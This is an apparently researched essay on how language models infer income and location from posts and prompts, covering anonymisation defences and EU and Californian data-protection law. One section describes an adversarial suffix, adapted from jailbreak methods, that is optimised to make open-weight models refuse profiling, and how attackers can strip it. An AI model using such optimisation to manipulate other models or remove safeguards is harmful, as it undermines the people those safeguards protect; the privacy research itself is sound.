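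The list can include clues that the explanation leaves out. One invented writer mentioned a high income and the price of a haircut in Zürich. The explanation covered the remarks about money and the expensive city, and the list added "swiss" and "CH", the country's abbreviation.

On a small set of real Reddit posts, GPT-4o's accuracy was 78.6% without a defence, 41.4% after the original loop and 30.0% after TRACE. On invented comments, TRACE had a clear advantage when GPT-3.5 did the rewriting. When GPT-4o both rewrote and attacked the comments, TRACE did slightly worse than the original loop, with attack accuracy of 26.7% against 25.7%. With GPT-3.5, TRACE also damaged the text more, scoring 80.8 out of 100 on a measure that combines meaning, readability and the absence of invented material, compared with 91.7 for the original loop.

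### Income is harder to hide than location

Two of these studies give separate results for income.

| Method | Income, before | Income, after | Location, before | Location, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loop with GPT-4o | 61.2% | 51.0% | 46.3% | 7.0% |
| SEAL, three passes | 61.2% | 43.9% | 46.3% | 0.7% |
| SEAL, three passes, harder texts | 70.7% | 57.7% | 89.1% | 25.9% |
| TRACE | 51.3% | 41.3% | 73.6% | 6.9% |

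The TRACE figures come from a weaker attacker, Llama 2, and the others come from GPT-4. In every row, rewriting the text prevented most of the correct location guesses but less than a third of the correct income guesses.

The income figures come from few texts. SEAL's ordinary scores match 60 correct guesses out of 98 before rewriting and 43 after. Dipper, a program that paraphrases without trying to hide anything, reduced the number to 51, close to the original loop's 50. Dipper often added information that wasn't in the original text, so it may have hidden some incomes by getting the facts wrong.

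Much of the difference is probably due to how the clues appear in the text. A clue to place is often a single phrase, such as the name of a station, which the rewriter can replace with something vaguer. Signs of income are spread across remarks about rent, work, hobbies and shopping, so hiding them may mean changing what the post is about.

Some of the accuracy that remains after rewriting may also be luck, because there are only a few income levels to choose from.

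Nobody has tested these methods against guesses about neighbourhood income. They should work well against the look-up route, which needs a precise location, but probably less well against a model that estimates an area's income from what people there write about.

### One post in three steps

The commuter's post from the first section shows what has to go:

> The 6:40 was two coaches short again, so I stood all the way to London Bridge and still missed handover. And the rent goes up in April, so that's the bike fund gone.

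**Step 1: mask names, times and numbers.** A standard tool would produce something like this:

> The XXX was XXX coaches short again, so I stood all the way to XXX and still missed handover. And the rent goes up in XXX, so that's the bike fund gone.

The edit removed the station and the departure time, but her income is as easy to guess as before because the word "handover" and the remark about the rent are still there. The post is now unpleasant to read, and other passengers can't tell which train she means.

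**Step 2: generalise the journey and the job.**

> My train was packed again, so I stood the whole way and was still late for work. And the rent goes up soon, so that's the bike fund gone.

This version reads naturally and could come from any city with trains. Without "handover", a reader can no longer guess that the writer works in a hospital and look up the pay scale. But the post also no longer says that the railway company shortened a particular train, which was the point of the complaint. The second sentence still suggests that the writer is a tenant with little spare money.

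**Step 3: generalise the money.**

> My journey was bad again and I was late for work. One of my costs is going up, so something I wanted will have to wait.

A reader can't tell whether the writer rents, or whether she is putting off buying a bicycle or a boat. But nobody could give her advice about rent increases, and few people would bother to post something so vague. She still seems to have a job and a limit on her spending. Hiding that too would mean deleting the second sentence, which is half of what she wanted to say.

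### A suffix that makes the reader refuse

The other part of TRACE-RPS, called RPS, leaves the post as it is and adds a suffix, a string of text that makes a model refuse to profile the writer. Yan and colleagues adapted this technique from attackers, who use similar strings to make models ignore their safety training.

A program finds the suffix by trial and error. It starts from a hand-written fragment, replaces a few pieces at random and keeps the change if the model becomes likelier to begin its answer with "I". Once that is likely enough, the program also looks for changes that make the next word "cannot" or "apologize". It gives each suffix the score

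J = log P(first word is "I") + 5 × log P(next word is a refusal word, given "I")

If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.01, J is −0.22 + 5 × (−4.61), or about −23. Raising the second probability to 0.55 increases J to about −3.2. The program stops when the probabilities reach 0.8 and 0.55, or after 10,000 attempts.

Calculating the score requires the model's internal probabilities, so Yan and colleagues used this method only on open-weight models. On invented comments, four such models inferred between 50% and 57% of the attributes without a defence. They inferred between 0% and 6.5% with the suffix alone, and less than 5% in every test with both the suffix and TRACE. Rewriting had lowered Llama 2's accuracy on income only to 41.3%, while the suffix lowered it to 3.6%.

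These scores count a refusal as a wrong answer. An attacker who guessed at random whenever the model refused would have been right about 13% to 18% of the time on the same comments.

A writer can't know which model an attacker will use. A suffix tuned on three Llama models together also worked on two smaller Llama models, but this is weak evidence that it would work on other families. Qwen 2.5 sometimes began to refuse and then answered anyway. For that model, the researchers instead searched for suffixes that would push it towards a chosen wrong answer, and these lowered its accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%.

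The suffix is also easy to notice. The published example is about 250 characters of broken words and fragments of computer code, including a misspelt request for the model to begin its reply with an apology. A forum might well treat it as spam. It would not stop a human reader, who would ignore it, or a classifier trained to sort people by income, which cannot refuse.

Yan and colleagues tested two ways of getting round the suffix.

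| What the attacker does | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the unprotected text | 53.7% | 57.1% |
| Reads the text with the suffix | 1.7% | 0% |
| Cuts 8 to 64 characters off the end | 27.4% | 0.8% |
| Asks GPT-4o to remove odd-looking text | 23.6% | 33.9% |

They conclude that the defence is robust because accuracy stayed well below that on unprotected text, but cutting 64 characters left most of the 250-character suffix in place. An attacker who removed the whole suffix would recover the original post, since RPS changes nothing else, and accuracy would return to 53.7% and 57.1%. If TRACE had rewritten the post first, the attacker would recover only the rewritten version, on which both models' accuracy was about 23% or less.

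Removing the whole suffix may take some care, because it also works at the beginning or in the middle of a text. But somebody profiling thousands of accounts would notice the refusals and have good reason to clean the text. The suffix may stop a casual user who pastes in a post and gives up when the model refuses, but any lasting protection has to come from rewriting the text.

### Deleting only the revealing posts

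GraphProfiler traces each guess to the posts behind it, so a user might only need to delete those few posts rather than rewrite years of them. Khan and colleagues tested this on 30 people from each of two datasets, using only attributes that GraphProfiler had inferred correctly. They deleted every post it had cited, rebuilt its network of clues and repeated the inference. For comparison, they also tried deleting the same number of posts at random.

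| | Real Reddit users (age and sex) | Invented people (eight attributes) |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 100% | 100% |
| After deleting random posts | 88.3% | 80.9% |
| After deleting cited posts | 73.3% | 66.4% |

The starting figure is 100% because the researchers chose cases that GraphProfiler had guessed correctly. Some of those guesses were probably lucky and would have changed on a second run even with nothing deleted, so the comparison with random deletion is more informative than the fall from 100%. By that measure, deleting the cited posts prevented about 15% of the guesses in each dataset.

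Income inferences were among those that worsened most in the synthetic data. For one student who counted every yuan, removing the cited posts changed GraphProfiler's answer from "low" to "medium", while removing random posts left it at "low".

Since the remaining posts usually still revealed the answer, a careful user would have to run the profiler again after each round of deletions and remove whatever it cited next. Each round would delete more posts, and a failure to guess would show only that this profiler could no longer find enough clues.

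### Polishing a post with a chatbot

Many people already ask chatbots to tidy up their writing, which might hide some traits by accident. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, tested this with texts by people whose traits they knew. They asked three language models to rephrase the texts or correct the grammar, among other requests, without mentioning privacy. They then applied classifiers trained on unpolished writing to the rewritten texts.

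On polished writing, the classifiers' F1 scores fell by about six points on average across six kinds of trait. For gender, the score dropped from 0.694 to 0.623, still well above the 0.495 expected from random guessing. For age group, it dropped from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the random score of 0.244. The study did not include income, and a classifier trained on polished writing might recover some of the loss.

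Polishing also made the classifiers more likely to label the writers as older, male and Democratic. A polished post may therefore give a false impression of its writer instead of hiding the writer's traits.

Polishing a post removes very few of the clues in its content, because a good editor keeps the facts. A polished version of the post about the 6 train would still mention Cypress Avenue, and somebody could look up the area's income just as easily.

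### Telling a chatbot less

People also reveal personal details in their prompts, often because they think the chatbot needs them. Someone who wants help writing to her landlord has to mention the rent increase, but probably not the hospital where she works. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) measured how much people could leave out and still get a useful answer. Data minimisation here means a technique for choosing what to type, though the term also names a legal duty on companies.

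The program first asks GPT-4o to find the personal details in a prompt. It can delete each one, make it more general ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or keep it. It keeps a detail if deleting it and generalising it both make the answer worse.

The program then starts from the most private version of the prompt and checks whether the answer is still good enough. If it isn't, the program restores a little information and tries again, stopping at the first prompt that passes. With ten details and three choices for each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible prompts, so the order of the search matters.

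In real conversations that people had shared or donated, GPT-5 did not need most of the details they gave it. The program deleted 85.7% of the details, generalised 8.6% and kept 5.7%. A very small model, Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters, needed 69.7% of them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people who choose the most capable models can therefore withhold the most information.

The method is better for measuring oversharing than for preventing it. The program judges whether an answer is good enough by comparing it with the answer to the original prompt, so the chatbot's provider would already have received everything the user wanted to withhold. A practical tool would have to predict, on the user's own device, which details are needed for a good answer. When the researchers asked models to predict this directly, the models usually kept too much, often generalising details that the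 program had safely deleted.

The search also ignores anything that GPT-4o doesn't flag as personal. GPT-4o would probably flag the name of a hospital but might well miss "handover". Other models rarely recovered the exact deleted words, with success rates between 2.7% and 7.7% depending on the dataset, but somebody who only wants to guess an income bracket doesn't need them.

### What people notice in their own writing

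All of this assumes people know when they need protection. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) gave 240 American adults four short SynthPAI comments each. The participants judged which of eight attributes a language model could infer from each comment. The researchers then revealed the answer and asked them to rewrite the comment to prevent the inference.

The participants were only slightly better than chance at spotting what a comment revealed, although 78% used chatbots at least a few times a week. Nearly half were concerned once they knew what it revealed. Their rewrites blocked the inference in 28% of cases. ChatGPT's rewrites, made with the same information, blocked it more often, while those from Rescriber, a tool that removes personal details from prompts, blocked it less often.

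Paraphrasing was the most common approach and the least effective. "I had no seat until London Bridge" paraphrases what the commuter wrote and reveals just as much. Replacing a detail with something more general worked better, as did making the text ambiguous.

In everyday life, people would probably do worse than 28%. Wang and colleagues told participants which attribute to hide, but a person writing a post has no such warning and may see nothing that needs changing. An anonymiser could warn them by showing its guesses before they post. Staab and colleagues suggest using their loop this way, with the writer deciding when the text is private enough.

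### Posts that are already public

Anonymisation works best before a post goes online, because afterwards other people may have copied it. Staab and colleagues took the Reddit comments they studied from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts. Anyone can download a version of this archive, and editing or deleting a comment on Reddit doesn't change the copies people already have.

Quotations and screenshots cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If another user quoted the commuter's line about London Bridge in a reply, she could delete her own post but not the reply. Editing an old post can also draw attention to the words she wanted to hide, since anyone with an archived copy can compare the two versions.

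Old posts also have to withstand newer models. The loop stops when the current model can no longer infer the writer's details, but as Staab and colleagues acknowledge, this does not guarantee that a better model will fail too. A writer who later gets a stronger anonymiser cannot apply it to existing copies of her old posts.

She has even less control over what her neighbours write. The Nextdoor model predicted an area's income from an average of about 34 American posts, so changing one post would move the average by only about a thirty-fourth of the change in that post. If somebody already knows where she lives, rewriting all her posts would hardly affect the estimate for her neighbourhood.

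## Data-minimisation rules for companies that run models

A chatbot company receives users' messages as they typed them, so a model's refusals and a forum user's edits do little to limit what the company itself can infer. Laws can set limits, and the main one in Europe is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies that are based in the EU or serve people there.

Under the GDPR's data minimisation rule, in Article 5, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary in relation to the purposes" for which a company processes them (Better Regulation, *Article 5 Principles relating to processing of personal data*). The rule depends on two others in the same article. Under purpose limitation, a company must have a specific purpose and tell people what it is (European Commission, *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR*). Under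 storage limitation, it may not keep the data for longer than that purpose requires.

Data minimisation can require a company to collect less personal data, keep it for less time, and derive or use less of it. The GDPR counts almost any operation on personal data as processing, so a company that works out a user's income from her messages needs a purpose for doing so, even though Article 5 does not mention inferences.

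### A letter to a landlord

Suppose a user types this invented message:

> My landlord wants £140 more a month from April and I'm on Band 3. Can you write and ask him to spread the increase over the year?

Band 3 is a grade on the public pay scale of Britain's National Health Service. The message reveals her employer, her approximate pay and that she rents.

Collecting less would not help here, because the letter needs those details. The chatbot needs the sum to propose a schedule and the pay grade to argue that she can't afford the increase, so software that trims prompts would have to keep both. A company could fully obey the first duty and still hold a good estimate of her income.

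Deleting conversations after a month would limit what a hacker or a future advertising department could find. It would also stop evidence from accumulating, which matters more for some attributes than others. In the donated ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella studied, the first 5% of a person's messages was nearly as good as the whole history for guessing gender, but much worse for guessing country. With the invented values used earlier for one person's posts, a company that kept only 34 messages at a time would still have about two thirds of the signal in 1,000 messages. Deletion also achieves little if a note such as "tenant, low income" remains in the chatbot's memory.

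The third duty fits this case best, provided it applies to how an inference is used. The model has to infer that money is short to write a good letter, so a ban on inferring anything about income would make the letter worse. A narrower rule could stop the company from recording the inference, passing it to an advertising system or using it in next week's advice about laptops. Inspectors can also check a stored label more easily than an estimate that exists only inside the model while it writes a reply.

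The weak point of data-minimisation rules is that the company chooses the purpose. A company that gives its purpose as "personalising our services", rather than "writing your letter", can treat almost any data as necessary. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set an outer limit in October 2024, in a case that the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta. It held that a social network may not use all the personal data it obtains to target advertising without any restriction on time or type of data, but it did not specify how many days or which types of data would be acceptable. The same principle should apply to a chatbot that shows advertisements.

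### Whether an inferred income is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The information doesn't have to be true or supplied by that person. The regulation's definition of profiling includes predicting somebody's "economic situation". A "low income" label on a user's account is therefore personal data.

A neighbourhood's median income is harder to classify. It describes an area, and in a census table it isn't personal data. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, the CJEU held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. If a lender copies the median into an applicant's file and uses it to set her interest rate, its purpose and effect both link it to her.

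In a similar case, Austria's postal service used social and demographic statistics to estimate which political parties people were likely to favour, then sold addresses for election advertising. One man sued after learning which party it had matched him with. The Austrian Supreme Court treated such estimates as personal data, even though they came from statistics about groups.

A map of predicted neighbourhood incomes would not be personal data if it contained no information about any individual, but the posts used to make it would still be personal data while the researchers were collecting and averaging them. Article 5 makes this research easier because it treats further use for research or statistics, with safeguards, as compatible with the original purpose. A statistics office could therefore lawfully run a regression that would be unlawful for a tenant-screening firm.

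Many posts carry only a username. In September 2025, the CJEU ruled on pseudonymised text in *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), invited comments from former shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes and sent some comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told people their comments might go to Deloitte.

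According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that the comments related to their writers because they expressed personal opinions. The law blog Inside Privacy explains that whether the comments were also personal data for a recipient depended on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient could reasonably identify the writers. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, reads the judgment as supporting a "relative" view, in which the same file can be personal data for one organisation but not for another.

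Language models make this test easier to meet. Lermen and colleagues tested an agent that named two thirds of a group of forum users for a few dollars each, so identification looks like a reasonable possibility. The agent would probably do worse on people who take more care to stay anonymous. Some accounts in a scraped dataset may therefore count as personal data while others don't, and a company could not tell which without trying to identify the people.

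### Income is not a special category

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing certain kinds of data unless an exception applies. The list in Bird & Bird's *What is in a name?* covers ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic and biometric data, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Income is not on the list, so a company that infers it needs only an ordinary legal basis.

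The CJEU has extended the special categories of data to some inferred facts. According to Inside Privacy, Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian law that required recipients of public funds to declare their interests, including information about a "spouse, cohabitee or partner", which an official body then published online. A partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation. In August 2022, the Court held that data "liable indirectly to reveal" a sensitive fact belong to the special categories, according to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*.

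This does not make income a special category, but some guesses about income could fall under Article 9. If a model infers that someone is poor because she mentions a disability benefit, it has also inferred something about her health. Inferences from neighbourhood are less clear-cut. Living in a postcode with a large ethnic minority suggests a resident's ethnicity but doesn't establish it, whereas a partner's name usually does establish sexual orientation. The Court set no minimum probability, and a very low threshold would make almost every address sensitive data.

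### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in November 2025, in the Digital Omnibus package. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information which could identify somebody would not necessarily count. EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject this change. (The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together the national regulators.) On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed a position in the Council of the EU that keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

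Companies can already process personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. The other change, a new Article 88c, would have stated that developing and operating AI systems can be such an interest. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the original text required companies to weigh that interest against people's rights and to apply safeguards, including data minimisation and an "unconditional right to object". The EDPB and EDPS thought the clause unnecessary because companies could already rely on legitimate interest in some cases (EDPB, *Digital Omnibus*).

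The Council rejected this clause in an April 2026 draft, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported, but brought it back as Article 88bis in the October text. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that people would keep a right to object. noyb, the group that Schrems leads, is campaigning against the clause. Its *AI* (2026) argues that companies' interests would now generally override users' rights, because the text refers only to duties that the GDPR already imposes. The point about safeguards is serious, because a right to object in specific cases is weaker than an unconditional one, and people can't object to an inference they don't know about.

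A chatbot company could use such a clause to justify analysing conversations without consent. Article 5 still applies when a company has a legal basis, so regulators could ask how much of the analysis was necessary.

None of this is law yet. The Council and Parliament can't begin negotiating until Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in December 2026 that talks in Parliament had paused after a split in its largest political group.

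### California's treatment of inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act covers inferences more explicitly than the GDPR does. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's characteristics or preferences. In March 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers who ask what a business knows about them are entitled to see these inferences, which would include being classed as a low earner. This applies even if the business drew them from public records that it would not have to disclose, but it can keep its formula secret.

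The act also requires a business's collection, use and retention of data to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to its purpose. But the act's list of sensitive information doesn't include income. It includes precise location only if the data come from a device, so a neighbourhood that a model guesses from a remark about a train would not qualify. The right to deletion covers information that the business collected from the consumer, so it arguably doesn't cover what the business inferred.

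### Posts that anyone can read

Someone who complains about a train on a public forum can hardly object when strangers read the complaint. She may still have reason to object to an estimate of her income, even though it only combines her own words with a published census figure. But a ban on drawing conclusions from public text would also restrict journalists and sociologists.

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different test, contextual integrity, which holds that the flow of information should follow the norms of the setting where people shared it. The theory describes a flow by its sender, recipient and subject, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is passed on. The commuter told other passengers about a short train, and they might have sympathised or suggested an earlier one. If a screening firm turns her post into an income estimate for a landlord, the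 recipient, the kind of information and the terms have all changed. That use can break the norms she posted under even though anyone could read the post.

I find this a better account of why people mind than of what the law should forbid.

Forum members may disagree about the norms, and norms follow practice. Once most landlords screen posts, tenants will come to expect it. Nissenbaum accepts new flows of information that serve a setting's purposes better than the old ones, so somebody still has to judge whether they do. Her theory does distinguish the landlord's estimate from a map of neighbourhood incomes, because the map gives no recipient new information about the commuter.

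EU law is closer to Nissenbaum's view than to the objection. The GDPR has no general exemption for public data. Article 9's ban on processing sensitive data does not cover data that people have "manifestly made public", but the regulation's other duties still apply. In the Meta case, Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, and the CJEU held that this did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation for advertising. In 2024, the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI €30.5 million over a face-recognition database built from photographs on the open web. California's act exempts information that people have made available to the general public themselves, but by the attorney general's reasoning, an inference drawn from that information could still count as personal information.

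### A right to reasonable inferences

Data-protection law gives people more control over the information that goes into an analysis than over the conclusions drawn from it. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argue that the law therefore fails to protect people from the new risks of inference. Their proposed right would cover "high risk inferences", which damage privacy or reputation, or which are hard to verify and are used in important decisions.

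Before using such an inference, a company would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for it, that it is relevant to the decision, and that the data and method are reliable. People could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable.

A firm that estimates rental applicants' incomes from their neighbourhoods would struggle to show that its method is reliable, because ZIP code income explained about 4% of the variation in personal income in the Facebook study by Matz and colleagues. If the firm used forum posts, it would also have to explain why remarks such as complaints about trains are an acceptable basis for choosing tenants. A shop that used the same estimate to choose which bicycle to advertise would probably not have to justify its method this way, because the decision matters less.

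The GDPR already provides some of this protection, which is one objection to adding new rules. Article 5 requires accuracy and fairness, and Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. In 2023, the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025, it ruled for an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a claim of trade secrecy had to go before a regulator or court. These cases close part of the gap that Wachter and Mittelstadt described, but they help much less when a person makes the final decision and treats the estimate as one factor among several.

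Checking an inference may also require more personal data, since a company can't measure errors in income estimates without knowing some real incomes. It could ask volunteers, as Matz and colleagues did, instead of every customer.

A more awkward problem is that companies can pass a reliability test by profiling people more accurately. An accurate estimate of a stalking victim's income is worse for her than an inaccurate one. Wachter and Mittelstadt's other two conditions address this by requiring an inference to have an acceptable basis and an acceptable purpose. But regulators and companies will disagree about the moral judgements those conditions require.

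### What chatbot companies have told their users

Providers have been moving towards using more of their users' past chats and storing them for longer. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past conversations, and Google introduced a similar feature for Gemini in August. Both companies let users switch the feature off. Also in August, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products whether it could train on their chats. It said it would keep chats for up to five years if users agreed and for 30 days if they declined.

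Companies have also begun to use conversations to target advertising. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise content and advertisements from 16 December, initially excluding the EU, the UK and South Korea. It said it would not show advertisements based on conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. That list closely follows Article 9 of the GDPR and also omits income, so the message about the landlord would not be exempt.

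OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States. It promised not to sell users' data or show their conversations to advertisers, and to let users turn off personalisation. These promises limit disclosure, but OpenAI can still use a conversation to choose an advertisement. If it showed a debt adviser's advertisement to people who had mentioned rent arrears, the adviser could infer something about everyone who clicked. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of advertisements, which rules out using conversations to target them.

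### Which rule fits which harm

| Use of the estimate | Duty that helps most | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Individual pricing | Use less | Prices that follow area for other reasons |
| Credit and housing decisions | Use less | Other inputs that closely track area |
| Targeted fraud | Keep less | Criminals profiling public posts themselves |
| Advertising | Use less | Advertisements matched to the current message |

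A ban on inferring income would not stop some of the pricing that hurts poorer areas. In 2012, the Wall Street Journal found that Staples, an office-supplies chain, seemed to set its online prices partly by how close a customer was to a rival's shop. Areas that tended to get discounts had higher average incomes than areas that didn't, but Staples could have produced this pattern without using income data.

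Current rules mostly require disclosure. EU sellers must tell consumers if they have personalised a price by automated means. Since November 2025, many businesses in New York have had to display the words "this price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". A customer who reads this still doesn't know whether she is paying more than her neighbour, or why.

American fair-lending and fair-housing laws forbid discrimination on grounds such as race, but they don't ban decisions merely for relying on neighbourhood income. A lender that uses area to disguise racial discrimination breaks the law, though an applicant may find that hard to prove. Other rules restrict the use of area directly, so nobody has to prove what a model inferred. Germany's 2018 data-protection act barred credit scores based on address data alone. In a 2019 settlement with civil-rights groups, Facebook agreed to stop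 American advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit offers by ZIP code.

California's newer regulations, in force since January 2026, require businesses to start notifying people by January 2027 before using automated technology for significant decisions, including those on loans and housing. This requirement applies where the technology replaces or largely replaces human judgement, so it may not cover a landlord who reads a model's estimate and then makes his own decision.

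Criminals can't steal a profile that a company never made or has already deleted. A leaked list of customers labelled "high income" would save fraudsters the work of profiling them, and fraudsters won't obey a rule about proportionate use.

**Advertising.** The GDPR gives people an absolute right to object to direct marketing, including the profiling behind it. The EU's Digital Services Act also bans online platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people on special categories of data, but these do not include income. A chatbot could avoid most of the problem by matching advertisements to the current message instead of a profile, though a message about unpaid rent would still attract advertisements for loans.

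### Whom a regulator can reach

Data-minimisation rules are easiest to enforce against providers, because they are identifiable companies with offices and records, and the GDPR requires them to be able to demonstrate compliance. An inspector can compare a provider's stated storage period with the data on its servers, and users can ask for a copy of the memories and advertising categories attached to their accounts. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

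Whether a GDPR fine deters a company depends on the chance of being caught. If a practice earns G and the fine is F, the expected fine exceeds the gain when the probability of a fine is above G/F. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €400 million. If it earned €30 million from inferred incomes, the threshold would be 7.5%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and at a fine of €40 million the threshold would be 75%. Fines can also be hard to collect. Clearview, for example, has no office in the EU and disputes that the GDPR applies to it.

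A business that buys access to a model, such as a lender, is legally responsible for its own decisions. Even if it keeps no record of a guess about an applicant's income, testers can submit applications that differ only in postcode and compare the results. This works for a bank that handles thousands of applications, but not for a landlord with one flat who pastes an applicant's posts into a chatbot, since the applicant will probably never learn why the landlord chose somebody else.

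Data-protection law can do little about an individual who runs an open-weight model at home. The GDPR exempts "purely personal or household activity", which may cover someone who is merely curious about a neighbour. The exemption ends if that person publishes the result on the open internet. In 2003, the CJEU refused to apply an earlier version of it to a Swedish woman who had put details about fellow church volunteers on a web page. But a model on a laptop leaves no record with any company, so the police or a court can usually act only after harassment or fraud has begun.

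The forum that hosts the posts also has duties under Article 5, and it is easier to find than the person profiling its members. A regulator could ask why it keeps fifteen years of ordinary posts available for bulk download.
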